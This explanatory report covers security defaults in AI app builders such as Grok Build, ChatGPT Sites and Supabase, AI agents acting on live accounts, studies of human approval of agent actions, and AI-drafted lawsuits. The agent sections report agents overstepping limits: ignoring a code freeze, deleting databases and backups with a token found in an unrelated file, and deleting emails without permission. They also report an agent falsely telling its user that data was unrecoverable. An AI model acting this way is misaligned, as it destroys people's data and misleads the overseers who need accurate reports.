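The number of apps also matters. Replacing the weakest model in the replay test with the middle one cut repeated mistakes by about a third. The number of new Lovable projects rose from about 700,000 a week to 1.2 million over roughly the same period as Crissy Field's data. If every new project had made a third fewer of these mistakes, their total would still have grown by about a tenth.

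A better model also does not improve an app that its owner has stopped changing. If the groomer published the booking system in March, the customer table will keep the same rules until somebody edits them, even if the model has improved by September.

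## Changing what is public by default

People who never open the settings page rely on the default, which can protect them if it is safe or expose thousands of them in the same way if it is not. Microsoft had to choose between a safe and an unsafe default for one of its products in 2021, and several AI platforms have faced the same choice since.

### Microsoft's open lists

Power Apps is a Microsoft product for building business apps with little code. Its "portals" feature lets an organisation set up a public website where, for example, residents can book a vaccination. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) explains how these websites came to expose private records:

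1. A portal keeps its records in tables and displays them through lists.
2. The owner can switch on a data feed for a list, which lets other programs fetch its records.
3. Each table has permissions that keep strangers out, but in 2021 a list ignored them unless the owner also ticked "Enable Table Permissions" on another settings tab. The box started out unticked.

The security firm Zenity points out that the default alone exposed nothing, because strangers could see the data only through a feed or a page. But an owner who switched on the feed and overlooked the box published the whole list. Anyone could then find it by adding "_odata" to the portal's address.

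UpGuard found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals. It notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself, and counted 38 million exposed records in all. The number of people affected was probably much lower. For example, two lists on Indiana's main portal held a total of 1,087,240 records about 749,618 people.

When UpGuard reported the problem in June 2021, Microsoft closed the case after five days because it considered the behaviour "by design". That was defensible, since the documentation warned owners about open feeds and Microsoft advertised anonymous access as a feature. A vaccination website has to show strangers which appointments are free while hiding who has booked the others. UpGuard agreed that this was not strictly a flaw in the software, but argued that a company should change its product when so many customers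 make the same mistake with it. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had missed the open lists even after reviewing their apps' security.

Microsoft changed the default in early August, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). New portals now start with table permissions switched on, and Microsoft released a tool that finds open lists in older portals.

SiliconANGLE adds that the vast majority of the affected apps UpGuard had found were no longer public by late August, including all those with sensitive data. This doesn't show how much the new default helped, because American Airlines and Maryland's health department had closed their lists by 6 July, within days of hearing from UpGuard and about a month before the default changed. Measuring that effect would require comparing portals created before August with those created afterwards.

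IT teams rather than amateurs were probably responsible for most of the exposures, according to Forrester's *Our Take On The Microsoft Power Apps Portals Data Leak*. Forrester's reasons include that many firms stop other staff from creating public portals and that a non-technical person would be unlikely to switch on a data feed. The second reason is weaker now that an AI agent can switch one on for someone who has never heard of data feeds. Forrester concludes that tools for amateurs need secure defaults even more urgently than tools for professionals.

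### Apps that anyone could open

In 2026, three security firms searched for AI-built apps that opened without a login. Red Access's search covered several app builders, and Axios reported on it in May. In November, Claroc examined apps made with Grok Build, the app builder of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the results. Later that month, *Your Entire CRM Is Exposed Within One Google Search* (Melzer, 2026) reported on ChatGPT Sites, an OpenAI feature that turns a few prompts into a live web app. (A CRM is a firm's customer database.) Melzer works for the third firm, Pluto Security, which sells protection against such leaks.

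| | Red Access | Claroc | Pluto Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | Grok Build | ChatGPT Sites |
| Who could open a new app if the owner changed nothing | Anyone, on some of the tools | Anyone with the link, once the owner published it from the account Claroc tested | Only the owner and workspace administrators |
| Addresses checked | Not given | 43,551, of which 37,571 were still online | 16,666 |
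| Open without a login | 380,000 | 35,578 | 12,830 |
| Sensitive contents | About 5,000 with corporate data | An estimated 650 to 800 with private data | Confirmed by hand for 27 organisations |

Most of these apps did no harm by being open. Claroc found mainly games, calculators and landing pages, and its estimate for private data comes to about 2% of the open apps. The Red Access figures work out to just over 1%, although they are less certain. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* describes the same research but reports 5,000 open apps, close to 2,000 of which seemed to reveal private data.

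The companies mostly answered as Microsoft first had. Replit's chief executive told Axios that public apps are supposed to be reachable and that owners can change the setting with one click. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Lovable and Base44 complained that they could not investigate because Red Access had not given them the web addresses. Netlify did not comment. Changing the setting is easy, but an owner has to know there is a reason to change it. Red Access's chief executive doubted that it was "feasible to educate the whole world around security."

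SpaceXSI replied that Grok apps stay private until their creators publish them. Claroc agreed, but pointed out that the next screen has a setting for who may open the app. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) lists the choices as "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", and in Claroc's paid account the first was already selected. A creator who chose to publish a staff rota could therefore open it to anyone with the link without having chosen that option.

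The company also said that its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. Yet SpaceXSI and its sister company X had to take down 24 apps made by their own staff, including a sales map covering 594 accounts. If the safer setting was in place when staff published these apps, they must have changed it. We can't tell whether staff often did so without knowing how many of their apps stayed private. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that the open apps also exposed internal data from 30 other organisations. By 12 November, Popular AI had seen no confirmation that SpaceXSI had changed the default for everyone or secured the other apps.

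### Why a link is not a lock

In practice, there is little difference between sharing a Grok app with "anyone with the link" and opening it to "the whole internet", though xAI listed them as separate choices. Strangers can find the app even if its owner sends the link to only three colleagues and thinks that is fairly safe. Each app has its own web address, and every browser that opens it first looks up that address in DNS, the internet's directory service. These lookups leave records that other people can search, which is how Claroc found the apps without being invited to any of them.

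People have had the same misunderstanding about shared chatbot conversations. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, some with medical and psychological questions. 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* describes similar links to conversations with Anthropic's model. The users had created the links themselves but probably didn't expect strangers to find them.

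A platform can respond quickly to this kind of problem. In October 2026, a researcher showed that DNS records also revealed some links to items shared from an AI product called Muse. Muse switched off sharing for everyone within days, according to a post that Popular AI reproduces. That protected every owner, including those who would never have read a warning, but it also cut off people who had deliberately shared something harmless.

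### What the private default did not prevent

ChatGPT Sites had the safest default of the three, yet 77% of the sites that Pluto Security found were open to anyone. The default may still have made a difference, because the firm searched web archives, public code and search engines, where links to open sites are far more likely to appear. If only one site in ten were open, but an open site were 30 times as likely as a private one to appear in those places, 77% of the sites found would still be open.

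The gap with Grok Build is also smaller than it looks from the published percentages. Pluto Security's 77% includes dead addresses, which Claroc's 94.7% leaves out. Without them, 82% of the Grok addresses were open. The two samples came from different kinds of records, so even this comparison is weak evidence of which default is better. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of all ChatGPT sites that are open.

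The open sites show that many people override a private default. Melzer suggests they want a colleague or client to see the app, and the public setting allows that. Owners can also invite named people, but then they have to collect addresses and explain how to sign in. One open site listed the phone numbers, birthdays and wedding anniversaries of 425 people at a residential park. On Enterprise plans, an administrator has to allow public sites first, but a small organisation like a residential park may not have an administrator.

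In the Russian news report *Программистов сократить, ChatGPT раздать менеджерам. Что могло пойти не так?*, Antipov (2026) quotes no reply from OpenAI but says that the owner of the most serious example, a sales dashboard for a Fortune 500 company, restricted access after the researchers got in touch.

A private default for the whole app would not help the groomer much. Customers need to open the booking page, so the groomer would make the app public. The groomer needs a public booking page and a private customer list, which a single setting for the whole app cannot provide.

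A login screen doesn't necessarily protect an app's data. Melzer found apps that sent all their data to the browser before the login form appeared. Claroc asked Grok to build a customer list for a sales team of four, and Grok added a Google login. The app checked that visitors had a Google account but not that they belonged to the team, so an uninvited account could read, change and delete the customers' records.

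### Supabase closes new tables

Supabase, the database service behind many Lovable apps, changed a default for individual tables. This is closer to what the groomer needs, because the page can stay public while a table behind it stays private.

Supabase used to let the browser reach every new table in the main part of the database by default. Row-level rules limited which rows a visitor could see, but only if somebody had written them. Supabase (2026) explains that when the service launched, a person reviewed each change and switched on those rules in the process. Now AI agents create many of the tables, often with nobody reviewing the changes.

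The change concerns grants, which are permissions to reach a table at all. Supabase used to give three kinds of user (visitors, logged-in users and the owner's server) grants to read, add, change and delete data in each new table. Under the new default, none of them gets a grant until somebody writes one. The database checks grants before row-level rules, so a user without a grant can't reach the table, whatever those rules allow.

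| Visitors' grant on the customer table | Row-level rules | What a stranger without an account gets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Switched off | All 900 customers |
| Yes | Everyone may read | All 900 customers |
| Yes | Customers may read only their own row | Nothing |
| No | Any of these | An error message |

Supabase introduced the change in stages:

- **28 April 2026:** People who created a new project could choose the new behaviour.
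- **30 May:** It started to become the default for new projects, over a few weeks. Coveralls (2026), a service that records software tests, shows that Supabase's command-line tool followed on 10 June.
- **30 October:** This was the date Supabase set for extending the new default to existing projects.

Existing tables keep their grants at every stage, so only tables that the groomer adds later start without them.

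### What broke, and who repairs it

An app that tries to use a table without a grant gets an error. This can affect any owner whose scripts create tables and rely on the browser having access by default. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026), from a developer news site, expects most of the trouble to come from old scripts and templates that never needed a grant. It calls the change sensible because an app that fails with a visible error is better than one that silently exposes data.

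Supabase tried to limit the damage by marking affected tables in its security tool and emailing the owners of all active projects several times. The emails were written for developers. One sent before 30 May says a new table needs "an explicit GRANT before supabase-js, PostgREST, or GraphQL can access it." The groomer would probably paste this into the AI tool and ask what to do.

Suppose the groomer asks for a loyalty scheme in November. The AI creates a table for the points, the page fails to load them, and the error message includes the exact command that would grant the missing permission. Supabase added this hint so that an AI agent could correct itself. The agent runs the command, the page works, and the groomer never learns that there was a decision to make. The table is now open again, unless the agent has also written correct row-level rules, as Supabase recommends.

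There is some reason to worry about this, because fixing an error by weakening security was one of the failure modes in the audit by Deng and colleagues. An AI platform could also include the grant in its template for every new table, which would prevent the errors but remove most of the protection. Supabase advises companies that create projects for their customers to write the grant, the row-level rules and the command that switches those rules on in a single step. This is good advice, but it works only if the AI gets the rules right.

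AI app builders can write row-level rules that still let everyone read the data. Naryzhnykh (2026), in *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security*, reconstructs the kind of rules they write, based on experience of taking over such apps. In the example, the AI has turned on row-level rules for every table, but several tables have a rule called "Enable read access for all users". The app needs grants on these tables to display their contents, and once it has them, the new default would not help.

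The new default is therefore weakest for the table that matters most to the groomer. The booking page needs the customer table, so the AI will grant access to it, and its protection then depends entirely on the rules. The default is more useful for tables that no page requests. If the AI makes a spare copy of the customer list before changing something and forgets to delete it, the copy stays closed because no error prompts anyone to open it. Under the old default, any visitor who guessed the copy's name could have requested it.

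Supabase could also measure the effect of the new default, because it introduced the change gradually in May and June. Some projects created in those weeks had the new default and others presumably did not, so Supabase could compare how many in each group exposed personal data a few months later. It would have to count exposed data rather than missing grants, because AI tools may have added the grants back. UpGuard's scan of Supabase websites did not compare projects from before and after the change, so it cannot show the effect.

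### A default set by law

Supabase and Microsoft changed their defaults by choice, but UK law now requires some manufacturers to set safer ones. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices sold in the UK, such as home cameras. Each device must have its own password or one the buyer chooses, and manufacturers can't use passwords that simply count upwards from one device to the next. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had shown in 2016 how easily an attacker could take over cameras and routers that still used their factory passwords.

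Passwords suit such a law unusually well. Hardly any buyer wants to share a password with thousands of strangers, so the safe setting suits almost everyone. An inspector can also test compliance by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing their passwords. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

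The ban's effect on attacks is harder to measure. Cameras sold before April 2024 may stay in use for years with their old passwords, much as old Supabase tables keep their grants. Manufacturers often sell the same model in several countries, so a fall in attacks outside the UK might also be due to the law. Buyers who have to set their own passwords can also choose weak ones.

The Act covers devices, so it would not apply to the groomer's booking system. A similar rule for apps would be harder to write, because an inspector can recognise a shared password but would need to know what a database table is for before deciding whether strangers should see it.

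Software that people install on their own computers has the same problem. Intruder, a security firm that scanned about a million services exposed to the internet, found many AI tools that seemed freshly installed and had no login. Their source code showed that the developers had left the login off by default. This setting may be convenient for someone trying out a tool on a laptop, but it is dangerous on a server that strangers can reach.

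### What a safer default costs

Claroc's figures allow a rough estimate of the inconvenience. Suppose Grok Build had set every published app to "Only you" by default and that changing this took ten seconds. Making all 35,578 apps public would have taken their creators about 99 hours in total, or seven to nine minutes for each of the 650 to 800 apps with private data. That is a small inconvenience for keeping a hospital's staff list off the internet. If half the creators with private data had made their apps public anyway, the time spent per protected app would double, which still seems worthwhile.

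But people stop thinking about a setting they nearly always have to change. If almost everyone who publishes a game has to click "Anyone", the click becomes a routine part of publishing, and someone with a list of patients may make it just as quickly. A safe default works best when it suits most owners, so that the few who change it have a reason to. This is true of device passwords and probably of spare database tables, but not of whole apps that people build to show to others. Excel's date conversion complicates this rule, because it presumably suits most users and still damaged thousands of gene lists.

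If the groomer's bookings stop working on a Saturday, the shop loses money, and the groomer may undo the change without reading further. Supabase's instructions for undoing it include a command that restores all three users' grants on every table in the main part of the database. Owners then have to close any private tables again one by one. An owner in a hurry may reopen tables that had nothing to do with the fault, although row-level rules still apply.

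Closing every old table on the same day would have protected more people, but it would also have broken every app that relied on one, all at once. Supabase found a compromise for another feature, GraphQL, which gives programs a second way to query the same database. Supabase announced in *Breaking Change* (2026) that it would switch GraphQL off in existing projects that were more than 30 days old and had never used it, and leave it on in the others. The company could similarly close old tables that no browser had requested for some months. A club's annual renewal form might break, and the groomer's busy customer table would stay open, but forgotten copies would no longer be public.

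Changing a safe default should also require a deliberate act. Grok Build's publishing process had several steps but did not require one, because the setting for who could open the app was already selected. Leaving that setting blank would be better, especially if the screen explained the result in the owner's terms, with a message such as "Anyone on the internet will be able to read 900 customers' phone numbers." The groomer could then choose correctly without knowing what a grant is.

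Supabase's error message raises a newer problem, because the AI may be the only one who reads it. If an agent grants access to make a page work, neither it nor the owner has weighed the customers' privacy. The platform could ask the owner to confirm before a table becomes readable to visitors. This would interrupt owners only when an AI is about to make a table public, but an agent that can use the owner's account might be able to confirm the change itself.

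## Agents that act on live accounts

An AI agent that uses the owner's account can do almost anything the owner can do there, including things the owner never asked for. A wrong invoice reaches the customer as soon as the agent sends it, whereas a badly protected customer table does no harm until a stranger finds it. The agent may then repeat the invoicing mistake every day, because the same instruction keeps running.

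### One wrong invoice every five days

A bakery might have an agent that sends 40 invoices each working day to the cafés it supplies. If 0.5% of them are wrong, the agent makes about one error every five working days, few enough that a clerk with the same record would seem careful.

Other faults affect every invoice. If the baker raises prices and the agent keeps using the old list, all 40 invoices are wrong from that day on. In both cases, the total depends on how soon somebody notices the fault and fixes its cause.

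| When somebody notices | Wrong invoices if 0.5% contain an error | Wrong invoices if all use the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| After one working day | 0.2 on average | 40 |
| After one week | 1 | 200 |
| After four weeks | 4 | 800 |
| After a year (250 working days) | 50 | 10,000 |

The old prices are easy to spot because they appear on every invoice, but the scattered errors are harder to find. If the baker reads 20 invoices at random, the chance of finding a scattered error is about 10%. For a 95% chance, the baker would have to read about 600 invoices, or three weeks' worth.

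The cafés will find some errors, mostly those that cost them money. A café will probably complain if it is overcharged by £30, but may not notice if it is undercharged. If half of the 50 scattered errors in a year are £30 undercharges, the bakery loses £750 without hearing about it. That is still far less than a clerk's wages, so the baker may be right to keep the agent.

### How an agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database

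Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025, he spent nine days building an app for it with the AI agent from Replit, an app-building platform. He knows the software business well, but he was working without a developer, so his case is closer to the groomer's than most are.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and describes a "code freeze", a period when nothing is supposed to change. The agent kept changing code. When some of its database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

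Lemkin had not realised that the agent's test version and the live app shared a database. The freeze was also only a written request, so the agent could still make changes, and SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that he could not restore it. He recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reverses database changes. An owner who believed the agent might never have looked for that feature.

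Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduces. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said Replit had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones. He also promised a refund and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr adds that Replit gave the agent access to its own documentation so it could describe the recovery options correctly.

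Separating the test database from the live one is the most important of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes in a new app go to the test database first, and the developer has to move them to the live one. Replit's current documentation also describes a way to restore a live database to an earlier point in time. SaaStr still considers enforcing a freeze an unsolved problem, because the planning mode restrains the agent only while the owner stays in it.

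### What agents deleted in 2026

The best-known case of 2026 involves an expert, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox but deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, so the exact loss is uncertain.

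Yue thinks the real inbox was too large for the agent, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. An agent's working memory holds only a limited amount of text. When it fills up, the agent compresses the earlier text, and in this case it apparently lost the instruction to wait.

The most serious of these cases for third parties began on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent from the coding company Cursor ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds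 and removed the live database and the backups in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data has since been restored.

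Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, which lists the safety rules the agent broke. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusation, but it fits Crane's statement that the project had written rules against destructive commands.

Some owners had less technical experience. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop and remove temporary files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the deletion bypassed the Trash folder and that standard recovery tools failed. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor, lost a year of lecture notes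 and a syllabus after asking Claude to renumber pages.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a less certain case. The article relies on a Swedish newspaper's unnamed sources, and the broadcaster blames "the human factor" instead of AI.

| Whose data | What disappeared | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Lemkin | A live database | A recovery that the agent had called impossible |
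| PocketOS | A live database and its backups | Railway, apparently from copies it keeps elsewhere |
| The Davidov family | More than 15,000 photos | Apple's support staff, through iCloud |
| William Baude | Lecture notes and a syllabus | Dropbox |
| A Swedish television show | A finished season | Nothing, so the editors must recut it from the raw footage |

We cannot tell from these cases how often agents delete things. Several of the owners had large audiences, and people who lose a few files may never mention it. All the cases involve deletion, which is easier to notice than a message to the wrong customer or an unnecessary purchase. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for purchases as murky.

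*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Watching the agent would not necessarily have helped. At more than 400 files a second, an owner who took ten seconds to react would still have lost thousands.

### Do people read what they approve?

Many agents ask for permission before they act, but people often let them run without it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they were still overseeing the agent, but by stepping in when something went wrong. That may be true of programmers who can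 tell when something is going wrong, but the groomer could not oversee database commands this way.

Users who keep approval prompts switched on approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that people approve without looking. A better test is whether they notice a dangerous request.

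Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to just 943.

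The testers may have been less careful than owners because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also makes the automated check, so it is not a neutral judge. But the gap is large, and other evidence supports the finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review was part of the problem in 105 of them. Some users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. Others saw prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

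People without software experience do better when the prompts are in plain language, though still not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, and the reviewer let the rest through. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

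| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI reviewer, then the participant | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 40% |

Writing rules in advance helped less than might be expected. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, outside the random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

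In the second group, the AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. It also referred 3 of the 11 necessary actions. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three necessary actions. Blocking a necessary action might be acceptable when the action is a deletion, but not when it is booking a taxi to the airport.

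Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which most travellers would hardly mind. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. No real money or files were at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts, at least until the prompts become routine.

Plain language also can't supply information that is missing from the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that whether an action is acceptable may depend on facts outside the action. "Send an invoice for £85 to the Corner Café?" looks harmless unless the baker knows that the agent already sent the same invoice on Tuesday.

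Approval prompts therefore give some protection to people who understand what they are approving, but very little to people who see only a command. Even people who understand the prompts are protected only if there are few enough that they keep reading them. For the many people who don't, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only one alternative, an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Anthropic began making its own reviewer the default in most Claude apps in late October 2026, although the published tests covered only Claude Code.

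### Safeguards that work without the owner's attention

Separate test and live data would have protected Lemkin. Crane had a separate test environment but still lost the live data, because the token that the agent found worked in both. He had created the token to manage web addresses and says that Railway never warned him it could do more. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. Separation therefore helps only if an agent working with test data can't also reach live data. It also does little for the bakery's agent, which has to send real invoices to be useful. Yue's trial on a test inbox didn't show what would happen in a larger one.

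The strongest evidence is for backups and undo. Four of the five losses in the earlier table could be reversed because another copy survived, and in the fifth the backup failed. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, but PocketOS's agent could reach the company's own backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes the same weakness at another firm. iCloud and Dropbox suit unskilled owners well because they keep copies without anyone having to plan for an AI agent.

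Railway's records show that a platform's defaults can affect whether deleted data is recoverable. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of 13 April 2026. Staff replied that deletions through Railway's programming interface were immediate and permanent, whereas dashboard users had 48 hours to undo them. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May, a week after Crane's loss, that both routes now allow 48 hours. But if an agent deletes the groomer's database at six on Friday evening, those 48 hours end before the shop opens on Monday.

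A sent email or invoice can't be undone, so the nearest equivalent is to delay sending it. If the agent prepares the bakery's invoices at noon and the system holds them until five, a second program could compare them with the current price list in the meantime. This would catch the old prices and probably some of the scattered errors, without relying on the baker to read anything.

Spending and sending limits would contain a different kind of failure, such as an agent stuck in a loop. A limit of 50 invoices a day would stop the agent from sending 5,000, though it would not prevent one wrong invoice a week. If the agent can spend at most £200 a day and the owner notices a problem within a week, the loss can't exceed £1,400. No trial seems to have measured how well such limits work for small firms. Yan's study comes closest, but its rules covered types of action, not amounts. Owners might also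 set a limit too high to matter, or raise it whenever it gets in the way.

Approval is more useful if the agent asks only before actions that nobody can undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours referring only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. In Anthropic's autonomy study, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask about 8 of them. Almost half the actions in that sample were software engineering. The bakery's agent mostly sends invoices, so nearly everything it does is irreversible, and the baker would again get 40 prompts a day.

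One prompt for the whole batch might work better, for example "Send 40 invoices totalling £3,400? Yesterday's total was £3,900." Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action is recoverable.

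Automations need an expiry date, because owners will not look for faults in automations they have forgotten. There seems to be no direct evidence on how well expiry dates work. The PocketOS case suggests they might help, because the agent used a long-lived token that Crane had made for another job, and it could not have used that token if it had expired. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens.

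Expiry can also do harm, because customers miss appointments if the groomer's reminders stop without warning. The platform could instead write to the groomer every six months with a summary of what the automation has done and ask whether to keep it. Many owners would agree without reading the message, as they do with other prompts. But owners who had closed the shop or abandoned the email address would not reply, and the platform could then switch the automation off.

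## People without lawyers using AI in court

When someone files a lawsuit written by AI, a clerk has to process it, a judge has to read it, and the person being sued has to answer it. Each filing may help the person who made it, but together these filings slow down the court for everyone.

### Who goes without a lawyer

Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The corporation distributes federal money to legal aid groups, which turn away close to two million eligible applicants for lack of resources. The 92% figure comes from a survey that the corporation published in April 2022 and has not yet replaced. PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a summary by one of the groups the corporation funds, reports that 74% of low-income households had at least one civil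 legal problem in the previous year and 39% had five or more.

The corporation was asking Congress for $2.1 billion, so it had a reason to stress the need. Its survey also came out seven months before ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap AI has since filled.

How often people appear in court without a lawyer depends on the type of case. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that before AI became common, someone represented themselves in 51% of cases in the main category of federal civil rights suits, 31% of foreclosures and 18% of employment discrimination cases, but only 3% of patent cases. Self-representation is common in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of US civil litigation. Most research on AI, however, covers federal courts, which have better records but stricter rules and higher fees.

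### More people are suing

Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out those that prisoners filed. The share with a self-represented party stayed at around 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, up from an average of 23,210 a year before AI.

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not have sued otherwise, although some may have given up lawyers who then took on other clients.

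It is hard to prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at the same time. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of the complaints in this sample, so the result shows that AI is common in court documents but doesn't show exactly who uses it.

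*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group because they presumably have less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for or with micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but these figures come from public court records. The comparison supports the AI explanation but does not prove it, because prisoners differ from other litigants in many ways.

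### How cheaper drafting changes the decision to sue

Zhang and colleagues also describe the decision with a simple model. Someone has a claim worth v if it succeeds and picks the best of three options:

- **Hire a lawyer:** the expected gain is π_L × v − p, where π_L is the chance of success with a lawyer and p is the lawyer's price.
- **Go alone:** the expected gain is π_S × v − (1 − a)d, where π_S is the lower chance of success alone, d is the cost of the drafting effort and a is the fraction of that effort that AI removes.
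- **Do nothing:** the gain is zero.

Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while people who represent themselves win 20% of the time and spend $1,000 worth of effort on drafting. Without AI, people drop claims below $5,000, represent themselves for claims between $5,000 and $10,000, and hire a lawyer above that. If AI removes 80% of the drafting effort, they represent themselves for claims between $1,000 and $12,000. Most of the increase in self-representation comes from small claims that nobody would have brought before, and only a little comes from people who stop paying lawyers.

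The model leaves out what a lawsuit costs everyone except the person who files it. A $3,000 claim is now worth filing because it brings in $600 on average for $200 of effort, even if the other side has to pay a lawyer $4,000 to answer it. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites an employers' law firm that counted 49% more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025 than in 2024. Some of those employers will have broken the law, and having to pay to answer a valid claim is part of how the law is supposed to work.

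### Whether AI helps them win

Between 1998 and 2017, before AI tools were common, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

AI-assisted complaints do not seem to do better in court than others. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) flagged complaints with several features of AI writing, such as sentences of unusually even length. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered. Federal judges want facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can supply citations more easily than facts about what happened to the plaintiff.

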